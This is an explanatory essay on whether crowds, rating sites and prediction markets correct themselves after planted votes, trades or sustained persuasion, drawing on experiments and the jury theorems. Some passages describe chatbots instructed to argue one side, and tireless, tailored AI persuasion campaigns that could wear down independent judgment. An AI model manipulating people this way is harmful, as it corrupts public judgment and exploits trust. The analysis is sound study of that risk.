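# Whether collective human judgment corrects itself against sustained AI persuasion

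## What it means for a crowd to correct itself

Collective judgment is the opinion a group reaches when a procedure combines its members' separate opinions. Elections combine them through votes, review sites through ratings, and prediction markets through the prices at which people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. People manipulate these results, for instance by planting votes or placing misleading trades. Groups often undo much of the damage, as when later visitors vote down an item that planted votes had raised, or traders bet against a price they think is wrong.

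It is an open question whether groups can still correct themselves when the persuader is an AI system. A chatbot built on a large language model (a program that writes fluent replies based on patterns in huge amounts of text) will usually argue for one side if its operator tells it to. In one experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants read a warning about a chatbot instructed to get them to agree, or in other cases to disagree, with a particular question rather than give a balanced view of the evidence.

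A crowd corrects itself when its own later actions move its judgment back toward what it would have been without the manipulation. That judgment may be wrong, so a crowd can correct itself by returning to a mistake it would have made anyway. Recovery doesn't count as self-correction if someone other than the crowd causes it, as when a site's administrators restore a tally by deleting planted votes.

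A one-sided campaign is an organized effort to move many people toward one conclusion, with a message that contrary evidence would not change. The conclusion may happen to be true.

A single push is a one-time manipulation, while a sustained push continues for as long as the campaign runs. Suppose honest visitors split evenly on a comment and ignore its running score, and someone plants 100 upvotes at the start. Approval is 75 percent after 100 honest votes and falls to 52.5 percent after 1,900. If the manipulator instead adds one fake upvote for every four honest votes, approval settles at 60 percent, however many honest people vote.

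### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting crowds dates from 1785, when Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. In the theorem, a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly. The voters are also independent, so knowing that one of them got the answer right gives no clue about whether another did. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises toward certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased toward the truth.

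If 1,001 voters are each right 55 percent of the time, about 551 of them vote correctly on average, and a majority needs 501. The count varies between elections with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(1001 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 16 votes. The majority is wrong only when the count falls more than three standard deviations below average, so it is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, even though each voter does only slightly better than a coin flip.

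A majority's reliability depends a good deal on how much better than chance each voter is. List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy* that 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.979. If each is right 51 percent of the time, the probability is only 0.737 with 1,001 voters.

The same mathematics works in reverse. If a campaign lowers every voter's chance of being right from 55 percent to 45, the expected number of correct votes drops to about 450, and the majority is wrong more than 99.9 percent of the time. Each voter has hardly changed, and the tally looks the same, since both elections end at roughly 55 to 45.

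### Independent and shared error

The campaign in that example does its damage by moving everyone in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 people estimate what share of a country's electricity comes from wind. Each guess combines a private error, typically 20 percentage points too high or too low, with a shared error of 5 points from a misleading news story they all read. Averaging the guesses divides the private error by the square root of the number of people, which reduces it to 0.2 points, but leaves the shared error at 5 points.

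People can share errors without speaking to each other. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider a jury in a case where the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Adding jurors improves the reading of the evidence, because individual misreadings cancel out, but every juror still sees the same misleading hair. As the jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches a ceiling, which is the probability that the evidence is not misleading. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling in a more general model, which covers shared deliberation and other common influences as well as shared evidence.

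Not every shared influence puts a ceiling on a majority's accuracy, though. *Odds Law* (2026) separates influences that only make voters more alike from those that can push each voter's chance of being right below one half. Under the first kind, the majority of a large enough crowd still reaches the truth, but slowly. If the correlation between any two voters is γ, the vote share of n voters is about as steady as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is about as steady as that of ten independent ones. Under the second kind, adding voters never removes the risk that the majority is wrong.

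That risk can be large even when the correlation is tiny. Suppose our 1,001 voters decide many questions. On four out of five, they have fair information and each voter is right 55 percent of the time. On the fifth, a campaign has misled them all and each is right only 45 percent of the time. Overall, each voter is right 53 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 independent voters with that accuracy would be right on about 97 percent of the questions. The majority of these voters is right on only 80 percent, and a million of them would do hardly any better. Yet the correlation between any two voters' successes is about 0.006, too small to notice by comparing a few people.

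*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) offers some evidence about where shared errors come from. Among 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams, those randomly assigned the same training shared no more errors than those assigned different training. Two teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. The teams may not have been randomly assigned, so the team result is only an association, but it fits the idea that sharing a channel of information reduces independence more than sharing a method. An AI model could become such a channel. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the possibility that people who consult the same three to five major models before making up their minds will adopt the models' errors, leaving a large crowd with only a few separate opinions.

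Discussion can make each person more accurate even when it makes the group's average worse, so a worse average alone is not a reason for people to stop talking to each other. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Mahjabin and Baten (2025) use this identity in *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* to weigh the benefits and harms of social influence. Say the truth is 50 and two people guess 30 and 80. They are off by 20 and 30, but their average, 55, is off by only 5. If they talk and both settle on 58, each person is much closer to the truth, but the average is further away. In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) reanalyzed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers and found that answers grew more alike in 90 percent of them. Individuals usually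 became more accurate, even where the group's average got worse. An experiment that measures only individual accuracy can therefore miss a decline in the accuracy of the group's average.

### Facts and attitudes

All of this assumes that the question has a right answer. Whether a video is genuine has one, as does the wind-power question, but whether taxes should rise may not. List and Goodin distinguish two views of democracy. Epistemic democrats hold that there is a best outcome independent of the voting procedure, and that voting is a way to find it. Procedural democrats hold that an outcome is right because a proper procedure produced it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the jury theorems do not need grand moral truths. A standard that a society has constructed for itself is enough, provided it existed before the vote. Many decisions also depend on both facts and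 values. For example, whether hospitals should get more money depends partly on what the money would achieve and partly on what people ought to value.

A crowd's answer to a factual question can be compared with the truth or with what the crowd would have believed without the campaign. For an attitude, only the second comparison is safe, so "corrected" can only mean a return to the view people would otherwise have held. Experimenters estimate that view from a control group that was not exposed to the persuader. The sociologist van de Rijt (2019) uses a similar standard even for songs and petitions in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. He counts an option as superior if at least half of people would pick it without knowing what others had picked, whether or not it has more merit in any deeper sense.

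Under this standard, a return to the old view counts as a correction even if people had changed their minds because the campaign taught them something true. The old view may itself have come from an earlier campaign. But the alternative is for the researcher to decide which political attitudes are right, and that seems worse.

### Four conditions for correction

Correction may depend on people keeping some independent judgment. If everybody copied the current majority, a planted lead would last forever. The lead shrinks if the next person's chance of choosing the planted option is lower than that option's current share of the choices. On factual questions, it also helps that people nearer the truth tend to be more stubborn. In one dataset that Mahjabin and Baten use, covering four politically charged questions, the correlation between the weight people gave their own first estimate and the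 size of their error ranged from −0.12 to −0.19. The tendency is weak, but it pulls the group's average toward the right answer. A persuader that made the people furthest from the truth the most confident would reverse that pull.

People also need to hear the other side, and sometimes very little of it is enough. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, subjects judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. According to van de Rijt, subjects followed the actors 37 percent of the time, but only 9 percent when one other person gave the right answer. Outside the laboratory, opposing campaigns may partly cancel each other out, but only if they reach the same people.

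More information does not guarantee that a crowd will correct itself. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 honest agents who held evidence of known quality and updated their beliefs perfectly on whatever they received. The agents converged on the truth when they could exchange a lot of evidence and met partners of every opinion. But when they mostly met partners who already agreed with them, the same capacity to exchange evidence split them into opposing camps, and the accuracy of the whole population was at its lowest, although some learning still took place. Nobody in the simulation lied or ran a campaign, so this is probably a favorable case.

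Then there is the fading of messages. The less of a message's effect is left after a month, the less the group has to undo by arguing or voting. Fading deals well with a single push and much less well with a sustained one. Suppose each message moves an attitude by 4 points, and half of the accumulated effect has gone by the time the next message arrives. The total after successive messages is 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 points, and it levels off at 8. It stays near that level until the campaign stops. (This assumes that the tenth message works as well as the first, which it may not.)

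The last condition is an outside source to check against. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, show why a vote alone cannot establish whether the voters are reliable. If a large electorate of independent voters splits 60 to 40, each voter could be about 60 percent reliable or about 40 percent reliable, since both would produce the same tally. Even a landslide may not be good evidence of reliability. About 98 percent of the votes in the US Senate backed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, which authorized the use of force in Vietnam. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that senators were 98 percent reliable on such a matter, and think it more likely that everyone relied on the same biased source, President Johnson's fabrications. Original documents or the eventual outcome of an event can show whether the majority was right, as long as the persuasion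 campaign has not compromised them too. For a pure attitude, there may be no such source.

### What an AI persuader might change

An AI persuader costs little to run, does not tire, and can tailor its message to each person. These properties could each weaken different conditions that a crowd needs to correct itself, but whether they do is an empirical question.

If AI lets one campaign hold a million conversations for the price of a few advertisements, whether people hear the other side may depend on whether its opponents keep up. They can buy the same tools, so there might be more argument from both sides without either dominating. A campaign might also be able to afford to spread its own version of events throughout the websites and chatbots that people use to check claims.

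An AI's tirelessness mainly threatens the correction that happens as the effects of persuasion fade. A campaign that never has to stop can renew its message before the last one has worn off, so its influence then depends on how much of the effect survives between contacts and how much each new contact adds. Tireless persuasion may also weaken independent judgment if people give up defending a view against an opponent who always has another reply, though they may just as easily get bored and end the conversation.

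Personalization could weaken independent judgment by making people's agreement look independent when it is not. People ordinarily take it as a good sign when others have reached the same conclusion for different reasons. But a tailored campaign can give a nurse and a farmer those different reasons, so if the two compare notes, each will seem to confirm the other's view. Personalization also makes it harder for the other side to respond, because the conversations are private. Opponents can watch a campaign's television advertisements and answer them, but they cannot read a million separate chats. How much tailoring adds to a good argument that everyone receives is a separate question.

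## Planted votes and reversed popularity charts

Planting false votes is one of the simplest ways to manipulate a crowd, and one of the easiest to study, because a researcher can plant them on randomly chosen items and compare the final scores with those of untouched items. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes a five-month experiment of this kind on a social news site, where users share links, comment on them and vote the comments up or down. The researchers started 4,049 of the 101,281 comments with a false up-vote and 1,942 with a false down-vote. The crowd corrected the false votes if the comments that received them finished with about the same average score as untouched ones.

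By that standard, users corrected the down-votes but not the up-votes. A false up-vote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to add a real one, so a 5 percent chance, for example, would become 6.6 percent. The advantage lasted, leaving final scores 25 percent higher on average. According to MIT News, false up-votes attracted more up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT or general news.

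### Why users corrected only the down-votes

Aral told MIT News that people are more skeptical of negative influence and more inclined to cancel a down-vote with an up-vote. Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher who was not involved in the study, described friends of the commenter stepping in. He also suggested that the asymmetry would make more sense if the site's users generally voted generously.

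Users' tendency to up-vote more than they down-vote could produce the correction without anyone intending it. Suppose an untouched comment gets eight up-votes and two down-votes, for a score of 6. A false down-vote would attract attention, so thirteen people vote instead of ten, and it would sway them slightly, so ten vote up and three vote down. Their votes add up to 7, and subtracting the false vote leaves 6, the same score as before. On a site where users split evenly between up-votes and down-votes, the extra voters would add nothing on average, so they would not offset the false vote.

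The voting pattern fits this account. The review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that comments with a false down-vote attracted more real down-votes than untouched comments, but an even larger increase in up-votes. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the researchers followed the same users over time and found little sign that the false votes drew in a different type of voter. People's opinions of the comments also changed. He says some users corrected the down-votes while others followed them, and the two responses canceled out overall. Individual comments could therefore have ended up too high or too low even though the average did not change.

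Reddit users did not correct false down-votes. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program that cast one random vote on each of tens of thousands of new posts and comments, then checked the scores four days later and subtracted its own vote. A false down-vote lowered the average final score by 5 percent for posts and 37 percent for comments. A false up-vote raised the average final score by 11 percent for posts but did not significantly raise it for comments.

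The figures for comments are less trustworthy than those for posts. Each comment had an equal chance of getting an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, yet the up-vote group contains 35,704 comments and the untouched group only 28,952. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The three groups of posts are nearly equal in size, and the down-vote did lasting harm to posts too, though much less than to comments.

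A likely reason for the difference between the sites is that the one in the 2013 experiment ordered comments by time, whereas Reddit ranks them by score and by default shows only the top 200 under a post. An early down-vote on Reddit can therefore hide a comment from people who might have voted it back up.

### The condition for lock-in

One false vote can attract others without producing a permanent change. Van de Rijt worked out when an inferior option can keep a lead it gained by accident or manipulation. His test uses a response curve, which plots the probability that the next person picks an option against the share of earlier people who picked it. In lock-in, an inferior option stays popular because its popularity keeps attracting new followers. This requires the option to hold a majority and the next person to pick it with a probability at least equal to its current share. If 80 percent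 of people have chosen it and the next person has a 60 percent chance of choosing it, its share will tend to fall, even though most people are still following the crowd.

In his example, only 15 percent of people would choose option A unaided, but 95 percent of the first group happen to choose it. Later people give equal weight to their own taste and to the choices they see, so 55 percent of the next group choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share drops to 75 percent. The table applies the same rule to further groups.

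| Group | A's share so far | Share of this group choosing A | A's new overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | 65% | 40% | 59% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 54% |
| 6 | 54% | 35% | 51% |
| 7 | 51% | 33% | 49% |

Under this rule, A loses its majority with the seventh group, but its share comes within 5 points of 15 percent only after more than 300 groups. The decline is slow because old choices stay in the total, and each halving of the remaining excess takes about four times as many people. Whether the crowd has "corrected itself" after seven groups depends on whether that means changing the winner or getting the margin right.

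Van de Rijt then checked earlier experiments against his condition and found that Asch's line-judging subjects fell far short of it. Only 37 percent followed a unanimous wrong group, and a single dissenter cut that to 9 percent, although the wrong answer still had 87.5 percent support. If people had answered in a long chain, the first dissenter would probably have ended the error quickly, though Asch did not test this. His subjects were not unusually independent, since a review of 133 conformity experiments placed his original result toward the high end for conformity.

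In an experiment by Goeree and colleagues (2007), each subject privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, one with more red balls and one with more blue. Subjects then saw all the earlier guesses, guessed which urn it was, and earned money if they were right. When several people in a row have guessed the red urn, someone who sees a blue ball should usually still guess red, because the earlier guesses are better evidence than a single ball. If everyone reasons this way, a run of wrong guesses can continue forever. Economists call this an information cascade.

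Real subjects put more weight on their own ball than they should have. When about 90 percent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of subjects guessed wrong, and when 64 percent were wrong, 57 percent did. This habit cost individuals money, but it kept the crowd from getting stuck on the wrong answer. The gap in the second case was only seven points, though, so somewhat more trust in the majority could have been enough for the crowd to get stuck.

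Early popularity had a large effect in a crowdfunding experiment, but not enough for lock-in. Van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) gave four donations to some Kickstarter projects and none to others. The first group went on to receive about eight times as many further donations as the second, so it started with 100 percent of the two groups' donations and received about 89 percent of the later ones. Its projects were not detectably more likely to reach their funding goals.

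### Reversed song charts

People choosing music face a different problem, because they have to find a good song before they can choose it. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) set up an online market where 12,207 participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In some versions, participants saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers let real download counts build up, then reversed the chart so that the most popular song swapped counts and places with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on.

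Salganik and Watts found that for most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run. Reversing the chart also reduced total downloads across the market.

Van de Rijt reached a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. In all 20 pairs where the swap had favored the worse song, that song's lead shrank. He judged quality by what people downloaded when they saw no counts. The two accounts are compatible, since a song can remain more popular than it deserves even as its lead shrinks. The experiment ended before anyone could see how far the recovery would go.

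The pair of songs with the largest swap shows how uncertain recovery was. The song originally ranked first beat the one originally ranked last by 99 downloads to 58 among the later participants in one market, and by 75 to 74 in the other. Van de Rijt counts both as recoveries, but the second is effectively a tie.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, offer an explanation for the recovery. They split each decision into two steps, choosing a song to sample and choosing whether to download it. Popularity affected only the first step. A high count brought a bad song more listeners but didn't make them like it. A good song at the bottom of the list could win downloads from the few people who scrolled that far. This kind of correction requires a quick, private way to check quality, such as listening to a song, which a voter comparing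 two economic policies doesn't have.

### A longer experiment

None of the earlier experiments ran long enough to show where the choices would settle, so van de Rijt ran one that did. He asked 5,068 people recruited online to make seven choices, each between two options, including pieces of art, song fragments, environmental ideas and movie stars running for US president. Among participants who couldn't see others' choices, 31 to 41 percent picked the less popular option. Other participants saw running totals that began with 100 to 138 planted choices for the less popular option and only 7 to 9 for its rival, giving it a starting share of about 93 percent.

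The first 100 people chose the planted favorite about half the time, far below its displayed share. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and later participants consistently preferred its rival. All seven false leads eventually turned into majorities for the better option. The crowd also corrected most of the margin. Across the 3,457 real choices on each question, the planted favorite's share was on average less than 2 percentage points higher than among people who saw no totals, and the difference was statistically clear only for the question about environmental ideas.

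A smaller version of the experiment restricted what people could choose. The computer picked two earlier votes at random from a pool that included the planted ones, and offered the new participant only the options those votes were for. If both votes were for the same option, the computer automatically recorded another vote for it. When an option has 93 percent of the votes, both picks will be for it about 86.5 percent of the time, and participants will get to choose between two options only about 13 percent of the time. If they choose the leading option in 55 percent of those cases, it receives 93.7 percent of all new votes and its lead grows. In the unrestricted version, its share would have fallen if 55 percent of participants had chosen it.

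Under the restricted rule, an inferior option keeps gaining whenever more than half of the people with a real choice pick it. That happened on two of the seven questions, the election and the environmental ideas, and the inferior option locked in on both. Van de Rijt concludes that when a bad option stays popular, the first cause to look for is a restriction on what people can see or choose. The Reddit result fits this conclusion, because a low score reduced a comment's audience.

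### When a narrow majority is enough

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024), which Van de Rijt co-wrote, later showed that lock-in can happen without any such restriction. It found that people often respond sharply to which option is ahead, and much less to how far ahead it is. When they do, the response curve jumps as an option passes 50 percent. The marginal majority effect is the size of this jump.

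Suppose that 45 percent of people choose A over B when the two are tied, 37 percent when A is behind, and 53 percent when A is ahead, regardless of the size of the lead. If a manipulator pushes A's share of the choices so far to 95 percent, only 53 percent of the next people choose it, so its share falls until it reaches 53 percent, where new choices match the existing share. Someone watching the share drop from 95 to 60 percent might think the crowd was correcting itself, but A would keep its lead even though more people choose B when the two are tied.

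Lock-in is possible whenever the jump is larger than the gap in appeal between the options at a tie. Half of the jump lies above the tied value, so in the example A's chance just after it takes the lead is 45 + 8 = 53 percent. With a jump of only 6 points, A's chance would be 48 percent, and A could not hold its majority. In a small crowd, a chance run of choices for B may still push A below half, but this becomes less likely as the total grows.

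Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 57 questions from three experiments, counting a lock-in if the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial. Lock-ins occurred on 27 of the 28 questions where the jump exceeded the gap, and on 5 of the other 29. Much of this strong record comes from a political experiment whose design made the jump inevitable. In that experiment, Macy and colleagues (2019) told Democrats and Republicans which party's supporters were more likely to agree with a statement, but not by how much, so a tiny lead looked the same as a huge one. Some trials may also have ended before a correction was complete.

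The same analysis explains why van de Rijt's own experiment produced no lock-ins when people could choose freely. On five of his seven questions, the response curve jumped by 7 to 23 points around the halfway mark. But his options also differed in appeal by roughly 19 to 38 points, and the questions with large jumps also had large differences in appeal. Gelastopoulos and colleagues think lock-in would probably have occurred if the options had been more evenly matched. His results are good evidence that crowds reject an option most people clearly dislike, but much weaker evidence about a close election, where a campaign may need to move only a few percent of voters.

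### Easy and hard questions

People also follow a majority more readily when they doubt their own answer. In the data that Gelastopoulos and colleagues analyzed, the jump was largest for geometry problems, smaller for art questions and smaller still for visual puzzles. These questions came from *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2021), where Vincenz Frey and van de Rijt had people answer one after another. Some saw how many earlier people had chosen each answer, while others answered alone.

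In Frey and van de Rijt's laboratory experiment with groups of 10 to 14 people, seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate, because early mistakes spread through the group. Their *Appendix to "Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd"* lists the results for 25 questions that people usually got right on their own. Over eight sessions, groups that could see earlier answers reached a correct majority 160 times out of 200, compared with 179 for groups that could not.

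The European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020) reports an online experiment with groups of 100 that tested whether wrong majorities correct themselves as more people answer. They did on easy questions, such as whether Michelangelo's David stands in Marseille or Florence, which only 8 percent of people answering alone got wrong. On difficult questions, wrong majorities showed no tendency to correct themselves, even after 100 people had answered.

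Earlier answers also became more influential as they accumulated. In Frey and van de Rijt's regression estimates, raising the share of correct earlier answers from 40 to 60 percent multiplied a typical person's odds of answering correctly by about 1.6 in the first half of the sequence and 2.1 in the second. A majority of 30 out of 50 seems more convincing than one of 3 out of 5. A late correction therefore has to overcome stronger influence from earlier votes, as well as a larger number of them.

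Copying can occasionally help a crowd whose members tend to be wrong. On questions that most people missed on their own, groups of 100 reached a correct majority 9 percent of the time when members answered independently and 30 percent of the time when they saw earlier answers. Seeing others' choices made the result depend more on who went first, so a few lucky early answers could lead to a correct majority. The same effect hurts a crowd that would have been right on its own.

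A manipulator could plant the kind of early mistakes that arose on their own in Frey and van de Rijt's study. A few false early answers to a hard question would look just like honest errors, and people unsure of the answer would have little reason to reject them.

### A single push against a large crowd

Muchnik and colleagues cast one false vote per comment, and Salganik and Watts reversed each song chart once. Neither team intervened again. In van de Rijt's main experiment, the planted choices made up only 3 or 4 percent of the final total, so a false lead could survive only if real people kept renewing it. He argues that a powerful organization could not create lasting agreement just by announcing a position and relying on imitation to spread it. He concedes that someone who can manipulate popularity figures may profit from a temporary distortion. A temporary lead may be enough for a campaign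 if the vote takes place before the crowd corrects it.

Each new false vote could restore some of the lead that honest voters had removed. In the restricted version of van de Rijt's experiment, automatic votes kept arriving and two of the seven questions locked in, but those votes followed the existing totals and were not meant to protect one side. None of these crowds faced an opponent who watched the score and added false votes whenever the lead shrank.

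## Planted trades in prediction markets

Unlike someone who votes down an overrated comment, a trader who corrects a price can make money. If a prediction-market contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 62 cents implies a probability of about 62 percent. Suppose a manipulator pushes the price to 70 cents without any new evidence. Another trader can then pay 30 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen and is worth 38 cents on average. Trades like this push the price back down, and the manipulator ends up with contracts that cost more than they are worth. The market has corrected itself when the price returns to where it would have been without the planted trade.

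Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that manipulation can make prices more accurate on average by encouraging informed trading. In their model, other traders allow for the manipulator's average target, so the average target doesn't affect prices. But they can't predict the exact target, and the resulting errors make it more profitable to trade on good information. The argument depends on some traders having good information, or being able to get it, and enough money to use it.

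### Early attempts at manipulation

For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on racehorses, canceled them, and compared each horse with a similar one he had not bet on. Because he withdrew his money, any lasting effect had to come from other bettors following his lead. The bets visibly moved the odds and attracted a little money, but the net effect was close to zero. Camerer suggests that some bettors read information into his bets and others didn't, and that their reactions roughly offset each other.

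Laboratory results are mixed. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that in markets Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran in 2006, traders expected manipulators to place biased orders and discounted those orders, so prices stayed as accurate as before. But *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2010) found that determined manipulators with plenty of money could destroy the information in prices and mislead people who relied on those prices for forecasts.

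Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied attacks on election markets. On October 15, 2004, one investor's sales on the betting site TradeSports cut the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 points to 10 in three minutes. Within a few more minutes, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a smaller attack that September, the price recovered in about 45 minutes. In the New York betting markets of 1880 to 1944, where party operatives openly placed bets, prices returned to near their earlier levels within days. Rhode and Strumpf also planted random trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets' contracts on the 2000 presidential election, and prices usually recovered within hours.

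The October 2004 attack may have succeeded anyway. It took about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

### Small pushes in 817 markets

Smaller pushes can last much longer. Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports an experiment on Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users, who could donate their winnings to charity but not withdraw them as cash. The researchers randomly divided 817 markets, on subjects such as elections, wars and artificial intelligence, into three groups. Their bets raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group and lowered it by 5 in another, and they left the third alone. The markets had 27 traders each on average. The researchers skipped any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

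Researchers bet once in each market and then watched the prices. The bets opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the two groups of manipulated markets. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

| Time since the bets | Remaining gap | Share undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

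The 60-day figure is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way, so the gap clearly remained. It also includes 46 markets whose questions had been answered by then, and a known answer would have corrected any false price. Without those markets, the gap was 5.9 points.

Several differences could explain why the earlier studies found faster recoveries. Camerer canceled his bets after about 12 minutes, and people who bet on horses every week may broadly agree on what the odds should be. Rhode and Strumpf made only 15 bets in Iowa, in two related markets, so they could easily have missed a small lasting effect. A 44-point fall in three minutes with no news also looks like an error, while a 5-point change looks like an ordinary shift in opinion.

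### Why traders left part of the error

A trader who corrects a small pricing error risks a lot for a small expected profit. Manifold uses an automatic pricing rule that raises a contract's price as people buy it. Suppose a market starts at 50 percent with a reserve of 1,000 contracts on each side. Under the simplest version of the rule, pushing the price to 55 percent costs about 106 units of the site's currency. Another trader can return the price to 50 percent by spending about 95 units on 201 contracts that each pay 1 unit if the event doesn't happen. If the true probability is 50 percent, this trader has an expected profit of 5 units but an even chance of losing all 95.

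Rasooly and Rozzi modeled traders who dislike risk and have limited money. In a simulation with 11 traders whose opinions differed widely, the price recovered only about 40 percent of the way, even though nobody changed their mind.

Recovery is weaker still if traders learn from the false price. In an extension of the model, a trader whose initial estimate is π sees a price of p and revises the estimate to λp + (1 − λ)π, where λ is the weight given to the price. With a weight of 0.4, a trader who believed 50 percent and sees a price of 55 moves to 52. The trader now thinks the price is 3 points too high instead of 5, and so bets less against it. At a weight of 1, all traders adopt the false price, so none of them correct it.

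Learning from prices is usually sensible, because they often reflect information that a trader lacks. The experiment did not measure traders' beliefs, so it can't separate the effect of learning from the effects of caution and inattention.

### Which markets recovered faster

The model predicts faster recovery in markets with more traders or more activity, and in markets where traders have less need to learn from the price. To test the last prediction, Rasooly and Rozzi checked whether each question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site where traders could find another probability estimate. The table shows the gap that remained after a week. It compares the upper and lower halves of the markets by number of comments, total volume and number of traders.

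| Characteristic | Gap if yes or high | Gap if no or low | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question also on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 1.2 |

All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5 percent level. Busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways that affect recovery. The Metaculus result suggests that an outside source helps people resist a false consensus, but only about 9 percent of the questions appeared on Metaculus. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, traders undid only 37 percent of the push in the first week.

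Real money made no obvious difference to how much of a planted price change traders reversed. When Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved 110 of them up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The initial 8-point gap between the markets moved up and those moved down shrank substantially but remained on each of the six days with complete data. Among markets with recent trading, traders reversed about 43 percent of the planted change in the real-money experiment and 51 percent in the original one.

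The chance to profit from correcting a price helps, but it only motivates traders who are fairly sure the price is wrong and think the profit is worth the risk. Automated traders looking for mispriced contracts did a large share of the trading on Manifold, but even they left much of the price error in place.

All of these were one-time trades. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that repeated bets of varying sizes would work better. If traders undo a quarter of a distortion each week, a manipulator who wants to keep a price 5 points too high has to push it back up by only 1.25 points a week, provided nobody notices the pattern. Unlike false up-votes, these trades put money at risk, and AI doesn't change that. But Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest that well-chosen comments might move prices, and AI can write those very cheaply.

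### Manipulators with a large share of the money

Even a rich manipulator may struggle to distort a market of well-informed traders. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one rich trader who always overvalued the same outcome. The rich trader needed about 40 percent of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error.

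Smart and colleagues also derived a formula for the price at which buying and selling balance. The error in that price equals the manipulator's share of the money multiplied by the error in the manipulator's valuation. A manipulator with 30 percent of the money who overestimates a candidate's chances by 20 points therefore keeps the price 6 points too high. The formula treats the manipulator's share as fixed. In practice, better-informed traders would win money from the manipulator, who would have to keep adding more to maintain that share.

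The distortion can last longer when other traders copy the market price or are slow to accept new information. In the simulations, small and moderate amounts of copying made little difference to the recovery, but when traders relied on the price alone, the recovery was clearly slower and the price swung back and forth. Stubborn traders made the market much less accurate only when they ignored almost all new evidence.

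Real markets may be more vulnerable than the simulation suggests, because each simulated trader kept receiving new, independent evidence about the election. Traders on a quiet Manifold question might see nothing new for weeks.

### Large real-money markets

A manipulator would need to trade an estimated $0.7 million to $1 million to move a market by 5 points on Polymarket, one of the largest real-money prediction markets, and have the news media cite it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) reached this estimate in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* by matching 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with news articles that quoted the site's odds. They divided the typical amount traded in a 5-point move by the share of such moves followed by a citation. The figure is therefore not the amount a manipulator would lose, and trading that much would not guarantee coverage.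 It is similar for obscure and prominent markets because obscure ones are cheaper to move but journalists quote them less often.

Ibrahim and Zaki also found that journalists cited a market about 33 percent more often in the days after a sharp, one-sided price move. News events could have caused both the trading and the citations, so the finding isn't evidence of manipulation. But if journalists cite a price that a planted trade has moved, the article can stay online unchanged after traders have corrected the price.

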